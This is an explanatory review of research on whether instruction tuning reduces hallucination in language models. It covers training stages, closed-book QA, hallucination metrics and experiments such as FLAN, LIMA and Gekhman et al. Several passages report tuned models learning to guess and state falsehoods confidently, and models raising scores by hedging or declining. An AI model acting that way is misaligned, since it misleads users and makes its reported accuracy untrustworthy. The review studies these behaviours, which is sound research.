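# Whether instruction tuning reduces hallucination by eliciting knowledge stored in model weights

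## What the question asks and how the answers are counted

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it states something false about the world as though it were true, researchers call that a hallucination. Instruction tuning is a later stage of training in which developers show the model instructions paired with good responses. Tuned models often answer factual questions better than before, including questions whose answers were not in the examples. One explanation, called elicitation, is that the model had already stored those facts and tuning got it to state them, which reduced hallucination. Opponents reply that instruction tuning teaches models to guess, or that it damages facts they had already stored.

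The dispute is about questions that a model answers from memory, without a search engine or document to consult. Much of it depends on how answers are counted, because a model that stops saying "I don't know" can give both more right answers and more wrong ones.

### How developers make a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run a network over a very large body of text and the network learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on the later stages of training, describes this single skill as the source of everything the model knows. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions, so it may well follow a question with five more, as if writing a quiz sheet.

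The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect pairs of prompts and responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. Instruction tuning is one use of SFT. The objective is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes in describing the recipe for the open OLMo models. A response full of facts therefore trains the model on those facts as well as on how to answer, whether or not pretraining had covered them.

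The next stage is preference training and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. Later work followed the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. After SFT, people compared the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and RL moved the first model towards outputs that the second scored highly. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although the smaller model presumably did not store more facts. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization trains on preferred and rejected answers without the second model. Another kind of RL bases the reward on a program's check of each answer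 instead of on human preferences.

Released chat models have usually been through several of these stages, so comparing one with its base model does not isolate the effect of SFT. Some authors call the whole sequence of stages instruction tuning.

### Answering from memory

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses the term "parametric knowledge" for the knowledge a model stores in them. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named the standard test of this knowledge "closed-book question answering" in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* The model receives only the question, with no reference text to consult.

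Their example question was when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born. In pretraining, T5, the Google model they used, learned to fill in words removed from text, which might include a sentence saying that Roosevelt was born in January 1882. At test time, T5 had to supply 1882 from its weights.

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models, now long obsolete, on question-answer pairs and tested them on quiz questions. Scores rose with model size, from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion. Accuracy on held-out questions typically levelled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps. One would expect such an early plateau whether fine-tuning mostly taught the model to use what it already had or mostly taught it what an answer should look like.

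*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, another early model, had trouble both retaining details and answering questions about the details it had retained. Later authors distinguish encoding, which is having a fact in the weights, from recall, which is producing it when asked. Elicitation can fix only failures of recall.

### The inference in four steps

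Suppose a base model fails the Roosevelt question, but the same model gets it right after instruction tuning. Here is the argument that tuning has therefore reduced hallucination.

1. The base model already stored the fact.
2. The added instruction data does not contain it.
3. Accuracy on such questions rises after tuning, so the tuning elicited the facts.
4. More correct answers mean fewer hallucinations.

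Each step can fail on its own, and evidence for one does little for the others.

It is hard to establish that a model has stored a particular fact. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small open models whose pretraining text is public, and at every size they were more accurate on questions whose answers occur in that text. This is good evidence that pretraining supplies the answers in general, but it does not show that a model encoded any particular fact in the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on hallucination for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

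A right answer also doesn't prove that the base model stored the fact, because the answer may have come from a clue, a habit or luck. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models can guess some kinds of fact without having memorised them, such as a person's nationality from clues in the name. A model asked for the colour of something may do well by saying red. Repeated sampling helps but doesn't settle the matter. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) drew 128 answers per question and counted how often the right one came up. They state that this count is a proxy for how readily a model produces a fact and cannot prove that the fact is stored or absent.

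If training and test questions overlap, a study can't claim that the added data lacks the tested facts. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work by Lewis and colleagues, who found large overlaps in popular question-answering benchmarks and significantly worse performance on questions outside them. Searching for identical questions is not enough, because "Where was she born?" and "What is her birthplace?" ask for the same fact. A study that doesn't check for shared facts may be measuring knowledge the model gained from tuning. Yang and colleagues first looked for test questions similar in meaning to a training question, then removed those that a language model judged to concern the same fact.

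Even with clean data, accuracy can rise for several reasons. Grading is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers that automatic string matching had marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. In 20 cases T5 had phrased a right answer differently from the reference, in another 20 the reference list lacked a correct answer, and 17 questions had no definite answer unless one knew the date or the source article. With such a grader, a model can gain accuracy by learning the expected phrasing, without recalling anything new. Tuning may also teach the model which answers are common for a type of question, which improves its guesses about facts it never stored. A rise in accuracy is evidence of elicitation only if these explanations are ruled out.

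The last step of the argument, from more correct answers to fewer hallucinations, fails whenever the model also attempts many more questions, because its wrong answers can increase too. But first we need to specify which failures count as hallucinations.

### False claims and unfaithful answers

Researchers use "hallucination" for two faults. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. A model that says Judi Dench was born in London, when she was born in York, has made a false claim about the world. A model that is given an article on the footballer Cole Palmer, who had left Manchester City for Chelsea, and says in its summary that he plays for Manchester City has been unfaithful to a document. An answer can have either fault without the other. For example, a faithful summary of an inaccurate article repeats the article's errors.

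Only false claims about the world bear on whether tuning elicits stored facts, because a model can summarise a text faithfully even if its weights hold nothing about the subject. Faithfulness and factuality can also move in opposite directions. In the leaderboard's comparison of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the faithfulness score rose by 4.6 points while the factuality score fell by 4.7. Better summaries after tuning are therefore not evidence of fewer false answers from memory. The lower factuality score does not necessarily mean more false answers either, because it averages measures of accuracy, which drop both when a model declines to answer and when it answers falsely.

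A smaller disagreement concerns hedging. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a wrong answer as an error, not a hallucination, if the model expresses doubt. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) grades an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the reference, "even if the contradiction is hedged". A model that learned to add "but I am not sure" to its wrong answers would score better under the first rule but not the second.

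### Right, wrong and declined

For short questions there are three outcomes: a right answer, a wrong answer, and abstention, in which the model declines or says that it does not know. Let *a* be the attempt rate, the share of questions that the model answers at all, and *A* the accuracy, the share of all questions that it answers correctly. Every attempted answer is right or wrong, so the share of all questions answered falsely is

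*W* = *a* − *A*.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) states the same identity in terms of probabilities. The change in *W* is the change in *a* minus the change in *A*. False answers decrease only if accuracy rises by more than the attempt rate.

Take 100 questions, put to a model before and after tuning.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
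| Right | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 45 |
| Declined | 30 | 5 |
| Attempt rate (*a*) | 70% | 95% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions (*W*) | 30% | 45% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 43% | 47% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 90% |

Accuracy rises by 10 points and the attempt rate by 25, so false answers rise by 15. The last row shows the hallucination rate, which from here on means the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model either answers falsely or declines. It rises from 30 out of 60 to 45 out of 50.

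The totals in this example also can't show whether tuning elicited stored knowledge. If the model's original 70 answers are unchanged, tuning added 25 attempts, of which 10 were right and 15 wrong. The 10 right answers might be facts that the base model could have produced but didn't, in which case tuning elicited knowledge in a modest sense. They might equally be lucky guesses, which would give the same totals.

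If the model must always answer, the attempt rate is 100%, *W* equals 100% minus *A*, and each point of accuracy gained removes a point of false answers. This holds by definition, whatever the tuning did inside the model. A study that forces an answer to every question and then reports less hallucination is therefore restating its accuracy gain. The hallucination rate is not useful in that setting, because every question not answered correctly is answered falsely, so the rate stays at 100% until the model makes no mistakes.

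Published results show that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give false answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company article published alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of its models on hard factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% falsely, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% falsely, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many false answers. These are different models, not one model before and after instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of tuning, but it does show that real differences can be more extreme than those in the worked example.

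"Hallucination rate" has no settled meaning, and the choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. OpenAI uses the phrase for wrong answers as a share of all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) has a version that leaves abstentions out of the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct, and this report uses that definition. The measures disagree in Wei and colleagues' results for two models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and the larger Claude 3 Opus. The wrong share of attempted answers was 79% for Haiku and 61% for Opus. But Opus answered far more often, so the wrong share of all questions was higher for Opus (37%, against about 20% for Haiku), as was the hallucination rate (48%, against about 21%).

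Strong current models do not escape the distinction. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the testing company's updated version of the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, which implies false answers to about 12% of the questions. That is a small share of the whole and more than half of what the model did not get right. The lowest hallucination rate on the board, 4%, belongs to a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon. (This benchmark also has a grade for partly correct answers, which one must subtract as well before *W* = *a* − *A* holds.)

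### The benchmarks

Seven tests recur in the later sections, five with short answers and two with long ones.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. *Natural Questions* (Redfield, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) consists of real, anonymised Google queries, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has about 14,000 questions generated from the database Wikidata, on subjects that range from famous to obscure. EntityQuestions (Sciavolino and colleagues) also turns Wikidata facts into simple questions, covering 24 relations such as place of birth ("Where was Arve Furset born?") and headquarters. SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues), which OpenAI's comparison above uses, has 4,326 questions, each with a single indisputable answer. For each question, at least one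 of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong when the question was written.

The long tests have no single right answer. In Biography, from *FActScore* (2023), the model writes a short biography of a named person, and graders split the text into single claims and check each against Wikipedia. WildHalu, from *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), applies the same method to paragraphs about nearly 8,000 people, places and things that users had mentioned in real chatbot conversations. It checks the claims against web pages because about half of the subjects have no Wikipedia article.

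On both long tests, the usual score is the percentage of claims that are true. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) measure truthfulness this way in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. The formula for short answers does not apply to this score. A model can raise its percentage by writing less, by padding its text with safe claims, or by declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues average only over the responses in which a model gives information, and they point out that a model could decline most subjects, get the rest fully right, and score 100%. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest score of their 15 models, at 93.4%, but it also declined most often, responding to only 73% of the prompts. Their stricter version gives a point only when every claim about a subject is true and nothing for declining, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored highest on it.

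## The view that instruction tuning brings out stored facts

The case for elicitation starts from how much less text a model sees in instruction tuning than in pretraining. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took a Google model pretrained on about 2.5 trillion tokens and tuned it on about 250 million, roughly one ten-thousandth as many. So little text can cover only a small fraction of what people ask about. If a tuned model still answers questions on almost any subject, it must have learned the facts in pretraining, and tuning must have taught it to answer questions with them.

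Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known form of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, their term for all later training, teaches it which formats to use with people. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to facts in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They regard fine-tuning as a lightweight way to train a model "to extract its own knowledge", an idea they credit to the researcher John Schulman.

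A base model may store a fact but fail to give it when asked, because it doesn't always continue a question with a good answer. It may write more questions instead. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists other common continuations, in which the model repeats the question, supplies background, or answers badly. Tuning makes an answer the likely continuation. Once the model has begun an answer, it can complete it with the same weights it would use to complete a sentence in an encyclopedia.

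The main experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are now long obsolete, but people still argue from them.

### Gains on tasks left out of the tuning

Wei, Bosma and colleagues tested whether tuning on some tasks helps with others. They rewrote 62 public datasets as instructions and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. To test a cluster, they tuned a copy of the 137-billion-parameter base model on the other clusters. The copy tested on closed-book questions had therefore seen no closed-book dataset during tuning. They called the tuned model FLAN.

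The base model answered 3.2% of Natural Questions correctly when the prompt contained only the task, and FLAN answered 18.6%. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 55.0%. FLAN had not trained on the benchmarks' own training questions, so it can't have been repeating answers from them. The gains probably didn't come from other facts in the tuning data either. When Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned the model on the same data, with the same facts but no instructions, it did substantially worse on the held-out task clusters.

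The design held out tasks but not the facts they tested. The tuning data included reading comprehension tasks with questions about Wikipedia passages, so FLAN was trained to give short answers to factual questions, and the data may have contained some of the tested facts. This overlap in facts is unlikely to account for 37 points on TriviaQA, but the training in short answers is a more serious concern.

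With ten worked examples before each TriviaQA question, the base model scored 55.1%, the same as FLAN without examples. FLAN scored 57.2% with examples. Tuning therefore raised the score by 37 points when neither model saw examples and by about 2 points when both did. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggest that examples help on closed-book questions by showing the model what the output should look like.

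This result supports the elicitation view's claim that the base model stored many of the facts. Ten examples in a prompt change no weights, so the untuned model must already have been able to answer the additional questions, whether by recall or by a good guess. But the prompt helped almost as much as tuning did, which weakens the case for tuning's role in bringing those facts out.

The published scores, including the base model's 18.4%, don't separate false answers from failures to answer. The test counts an answer only if it matches a reference answer exactly, so a base model that responds to a question with another question scores zero even though it gave no false answer. If many of the base model's failures were of this kind, tuning turned non-answers into a mixture of right and wrong answers, and false answers may have become more common even as accuracy tripled.

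FLAN's gains also depended on model size. Tuning lowered average performance on held-out tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggest that the tuning tasks used up a small model's capacity. The average includes commonsense and inference tasks, so it doesn't show how tuning affected factual recall.

### How little it takes

If tuning mostly teaches a format, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this by tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection. They used varied prompts but kept the responses uniform in style. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts.

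The workers judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as that of Google's Bard in 58%. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. In further experiments with a smaller LLaMA, Zhou and colleagues found that more varied prompts and better responses helped, but more examples of the same sort did not.

This is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a likeable assistant. It's weak evidence about facts, because the workers said which response they preferred and nobody measured closed-book accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues found that such preferences can mislead. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the responses from their best imitation of ChatGPT as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the imitation scored no higher than its own base model on factual questions. Tuning had taught it ChatGPT's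 style, such as when to use lists. Where ChatGPT would use a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned version did so 81% of the time.

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing models token by token. They gave a question to a tuned model and recorded its response. At each position, they fed the base model the question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, across 1,000 prompts, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs, whose tuned models had gone through SFT alone, gave similar results. The models differed most on words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In one response about a dog breed, they agreed on the word "Chihuahua" and on the animal's weight and length.

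So the tuned models took most of their content from pretraining, as the hypothesis predicts. The comparison is less informative about whether tuning made them more truthful, because two models can agree on a falsehood. The base model was also given the tuned model's earlier words, and continuing a good answer is easier than starting one. An average over all tokens can also hide the few that matter, since a single token can make a date wrong. Between 5% and 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, which is at least a dozen tokens in each of the chat model's responses of about 250 words.

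The other experiment used no tuning. Each prompt gave the base model a general description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples before the question. One example concerned renewable energy, one was a role-play about a detective, and one was a refusal to help with torture. GPT-4 then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including factuality.

| Base model | Question in a bare template | With three styled examples | Tuned version of the model |
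|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.50 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |

Factuality rose by about a point on a five-point scale for the two Llama models, and the examples are very unlikely to have supplied the facts. The prompt did better than tuning for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. In one example from Lin and colleagues, Mistral-7B prompted this way correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned version answered that it had not.

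GPT-4 may have rewarded style as well as truth, so these scores need some caution. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B plain worked examples instead of polished ones, its factuality score was only 3.56. Perhaps the polished style draws out more facts, but a grader biased toward polish would produce the same difference. Human annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations for its scores, which is some evidence that the scores are reliable, though approving an explanation is easier than checking a fact.

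A third kind of evidence comes from changing the weights only a little. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compared ordinary SFT, which adjusts all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a much smaller set of parameters. LoRA mainly changed how sentences began, and the rest of each response stayed close to what the base model would have written. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality than models tuned in full on 326,000. Giving LoRA more data made no significant difference.

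Human experts traced 87% of a sample of false or unhelpful phrases from the fully tuned models to training examples on similar subjects, compared with 13.9% for models tuned with LoRA. For example, when asked about the longest and shortest words in English, one fully tuned model took part of its answer from a training example about the longest basketball tournament. Ghosh and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, relied on GPT-4 to score factuality, so the same caution applies to their scores.

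A more recent result counts more strongly against tuning. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in a competition where a model must list every correct answer to a factual prompt from memory. Their instruction-tuned model scored 0.57 through its chat interface, and its base model scored 0.68 when they prompted it to complete a text. They attribute the difference to the weights, not the prompts. If they are right, the base model could recall more than the tuned one, and prompting it to complete a text brought out stored facts better than instruction tuning did.

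Researchers also disagree about what the superficial alignment hypothesis means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters have offered three different things as evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a prompt is enough. None of these implies the others, and terms such as "knowledge" have no agreed definition. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that LIMA and the prompting experiments show only that superficial methods work up to a point, not how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

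Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning changes more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites a study in which the gains from post-training kept growing with the amount of data. The paper's own experiments examine how models use what they represent about a text they are given. Post-training changed this use through weights in the early layers, and it affected the quality of the models' judgments. Tuning could still bring out stored facts even if its effects are not superficial, because elicitation would require a change in how a model uses what it stores, though such a change could equally make the model use what it stores less well.

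### Changing the kind of data

LIMA and the prompting experiments suggest that the amount of tuning data matters little. Gudibande and colleagues tested whether one could cheaply copy ChatGPT by tuning open models on its outputs. They varied both the amount and the kind of tuning data and measured factual accuracy directly.

Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. It covered whatever people asked about, including a good deal of programming. For the targeted dataset, they took ten question-answer pairs from the validation set of Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. One of the ten pairs was a question about the number of episodes in the first season of *One Punch Man* and the answer "12". They then tuned LLaMA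 models on each dataset and tested them on Natural Questions.

| Model | No tuning | Broad data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% | | |

The broad data made both models less accurate. The targeted data, which had far fewer and much shorter examples, closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues also increased the amount of broad data in steps, up to 150 million tokens, and found no improvement, and sometimes a decline, on tests of factual knowledge, general academic knowledge and programming. A larger base model did better on all of these tests.

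Elicitation can explain all of these results. On this view, the larger model answers more because it has stored more. Conversations about code and essays don't help because they don't teach a model to retrieve facts such as a singer's name. Training on 6,000 quiz questions teaches that skill, so accuracy rises even on questions that weren't in the training set.

But the targeted data could also have raised accuracy by teaching the models new facts, rather than by helping them recall facts they already stored. ChatGPT, which stored more facts than LLaMA, wrote the answers. The question-answer pairs imitated popular questions about Wikipedia subjects, so some probably stated facts that were also on the test. Gudibande and colleagues discarded duplicate pairs, but that would not remove such overlaps.

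Second, the answers were in the form that the test rewards. The researchers told ChatGPT to keep them to "just a few words", and the test requires an exact match. A model tuned on conversations might reply that Frank Sinatra sang the song in the film, and get no credit because the reference answer is only his name. Some of the fall from 17% to 10% may therefore be right answers in the wrong form, and some of the rise to 22% may be answers the model already knew but now gives in the right form. The paper attributes the losses to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

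The paper is inconsistent about whether the test questions came with worked examples, and this affects how seriously to take the result. According to the description of the method, three examples preceded each question, but according to the results caption, there were none. If there were three, the untuned model had already seen the right format, so more of the 5-to-7-point gain would have to come from recall or from new facts. If there were none, format could account for most of the gain.

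In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) separated learning new facts from learning how to answer. They gave four base models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families worked examples, then recorded each model's answers to multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. From the questions each model got wrong, they made two training sets, one pairing each question with the correct answer and the other pairing it with the model's own wrong answer. Tuning on the correct answers should teach both new facts and how to answer, while tuning on the model's own errors can teach only how to answer.

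Surprisingly, the models tuned only on their own false answers did better than those tuned on correct answers. On new questions from the same source, they scored 5.3 points higher on average. The advantage was 9.8 points on other questions in the same field and 7.0 points in other fields. It appeared in 45 of the 48 combinations of model, field and test.

A second experiment supports the same explanation. Ren and colleagues added a passage to each troublesome training question with the knowledge needed to answer it, so the model could produce the correct answer without having to store a new fact. Average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 42.8%. The harm evidently came from making the model produce answers it had no basis for, rather than from the correct answers themselves.

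Ren and colleagues conclude from this that instruction tuning aligns a model's behaviour with knowledge it already has. But training sets that mixed the model's own errors with correct answers usually did better than sets containing only its errors. They therefore propose that tuning should preserve the model's original ranking of the options. Among tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, those that stayed closer to the base model's ranking were more accurate, but for Llama-2-7B the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

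These experiments also compare ways of tuning with one another. They show that teaching unfamiliar facts does harm, but they don't show that tuning brings out more stored facts than worked examples would. After tuning on correct but unfamiliar answers, Llama-2-7B scored only 28% to 37% on the tests where guessing gives 25%, so it was a weak baseline. The model also only had to pick an option, which is easier than producing an answer such as "1882" without seeing four dates to choose from, and it had no way to decline.

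### InstructGPT's lower hallucination rate

Unlike the other studies, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a measured fall in hallucination on "closed-domain" tasks. The rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained from GPT-3. In closed-domain tasks, typically summarization, the user supplies a text and the response should contain nothing that is not in it, so they are different from closed-book tasks despite the similar name.

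Under this definition, a true fact that a model adds to a summary from memory counts as a hallucination, so a model that recalled more facts and freely included them would score worse. The fall from 41% to 21% is an improvement in faithfulness, but it is not evidence that recall improved or worsened.

The same paper does test answers from memory, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative more often than GPT-3, except at the smallest size. This is more relevant evidence for the elicitation view, but a model can improve on such questions by no longer repeating a popular myth, without recalling any new fact. When the prompt told the models to say "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, so part of its advantage in that setting came from declining to answer.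 InstructGPT's training also included reinforcement learning as well as SFT.

### Recalled facts or the right form of answer

A gain on questions outside the training data can't come from simple copying. But it doesn't show that the model now recalls facts it previously failed to recall, because learning the form of an answer would produce the same gain. An advocate of elicitation might reply that teaching the form of an answer is how tuning brings the facts out.

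The reply is partly fair, but it does not distinguish between two kinds of failure in the base model. In the first kind, a base model asked when Roosevelt was born writes another question, or gives the right year in a sentence that the grader rejects. In the second, it answers "1884" even though its weights hold the right year, and after tuning it answers "1882". Correcting either kind counts as a gain in accuracy, but only in the second does tuning replace a hallucination with a stored fact. FLAN's results on TriviaQA suggest that the first kind was very common, since ten examples of the right form removed nearly all of the difference between the models.

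A stronger demonstration would therefore start with a base model that already answers in the right form. Worked examples in the prompt get the model to do this, and a grader that accepts different phrasings removes most of the remaining effect of form. The experimenter would then collect the questions that the base model answers incorrectly and look for independent evidence that it stores the correct answers, for instance by asking each question many times in different words. The tuning data would have to exclude the tested facts in any wording.

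Even then, some wrong answers would become right by chance. Suppose the base model states a fact correctly in 30% of attempts. It will probably answer wrong at first, which puts the question in the collection, but on a second attempt it has a 30% chance of answering correctly without any tuning. The experimenter would have to retest the untuned model too, and credit tuning only with the additional correct answers. A tuned model may also reason its way to an answer from clues rather than recall it. Yang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, address this by making the model answer immediately, with no intermediate steps.

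To check whether tuning only improves guessing, a study should include some questions whose answers the base model cannot have stored, such as questions about events after its pretraining ended. Better guessing should raise accuracy on these questions too, whereas gains from eliciting stored facts should appear almost entirely on the others. The study should also report right, wrong and declined answers separately.

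## The view that instruction tuning teaches models to guess

On the elicitation view, a tuning example shows the model how to answer, and the fact in the answer hardly matters, but critics think the fact matters a great deal. When developers train a model to state a fact it has not stored, they argue, the model learns to write something that looks like an answer. It then does the same when users ask other questions, and makes more false claims.

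### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, made the best-known case for this view in a public lecture in April 2023, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The pretrained model has already stored that fact, so the example teaches it to state what it has stored. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo", which was missing from the pretraining text. This answer is also correct, but the model can't read it from the graph, so it learns to reply with a film title whether or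 not it has stored the right one.

Imitation can also teach a model to withhold facts it knows, if the response in a training example is "I don't know" and the model could have answered. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and applied this point to models that copy ChatGPT, which may learn to decline questions that they could answer but ChatGPT couldn't. Leo Gao had already argued more generally, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), that a model becomes overconfident when it imitates people who know more than it does, and underconfident when they know less.

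The person who writes the training data can check that an answer is true, but not whether a particular base model has stored it, and the same response may suit a large model but not a small one. Having a stronger model write the data doesn't solve this. Schulman predicted that small models tuned on ChatGPT's outputs would hallucinate more often. Gudibande and colleagues' models lost accuracy when tuned on broad ChatGPT data, which fits the prediction, although exact-match grading may explain part of the loss.

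Schulman proposed including training examples that express uncertainty, then using reinforcement learning (RL) to teach the model when to express it. Goldberg went further, arguing that developers must use RL for factual questions because supervised fine-tuning can only show the model right answers, while RL penalizes made-up ones.

Readers raised two objections under Goldberg's post. One was that in the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, models trained with SFT alone hallucinated less than their base models. That result concerns closed-domain tasks, not answers from memory. The more serious objection was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so training on "Solo" might store the fact. Goldberg had acknowledged this possibility, and thought that memorising a single question and answer did no harm but didn't help with other questions. Experiments can test whether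 it does harm.

### Tuning on facts the model cannot produce

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this view on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using questions from EntityQuestions.

The researchers first tested which facts the base model could produce. They asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to each question to sort it into one of four categories, a scheme they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

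| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

The model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, for instance, so that fact is HighlyKnown. It sometimes correctly gave Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District and sometimes gave Belmopan, so that fact is MaybeKnown. It never placed Benedict in Hubbard County, answering Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas instead, so that fact is Unknown. The categories are based on the model's answers, so an Unknown fact could in principle still be stored in the weights.

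Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, and tuned a copy of the model on each for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). None of the test questions appeared in training.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples (the other three categories together) but only a few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, deleting the Unknown examples from the training set left accuracy almost unchanged. As the model went on to learn the Unknown examples, accuracy fell, and it fell further when the training set contained more of them.

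A simple equation fitted to the results after each epoch describes this well (*R*² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*,

where *K* is the number of Known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the whole training set, and *U* is the same for Unknown examples. If half of the examples are Unknown and the model learns all of them, it gains about 3.7 points from the Known half and loses about 4.2 from the other. Stopping early keeps most of the gain and avoids most of the loss.

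Gekhman and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, which is reasonable here because a model tuned this way answered every test question. The result contradicts Goldberg on one point. Accuracy fell while the model was memorising the unfamiliar answers, a step Goldberg expected to be harmless.

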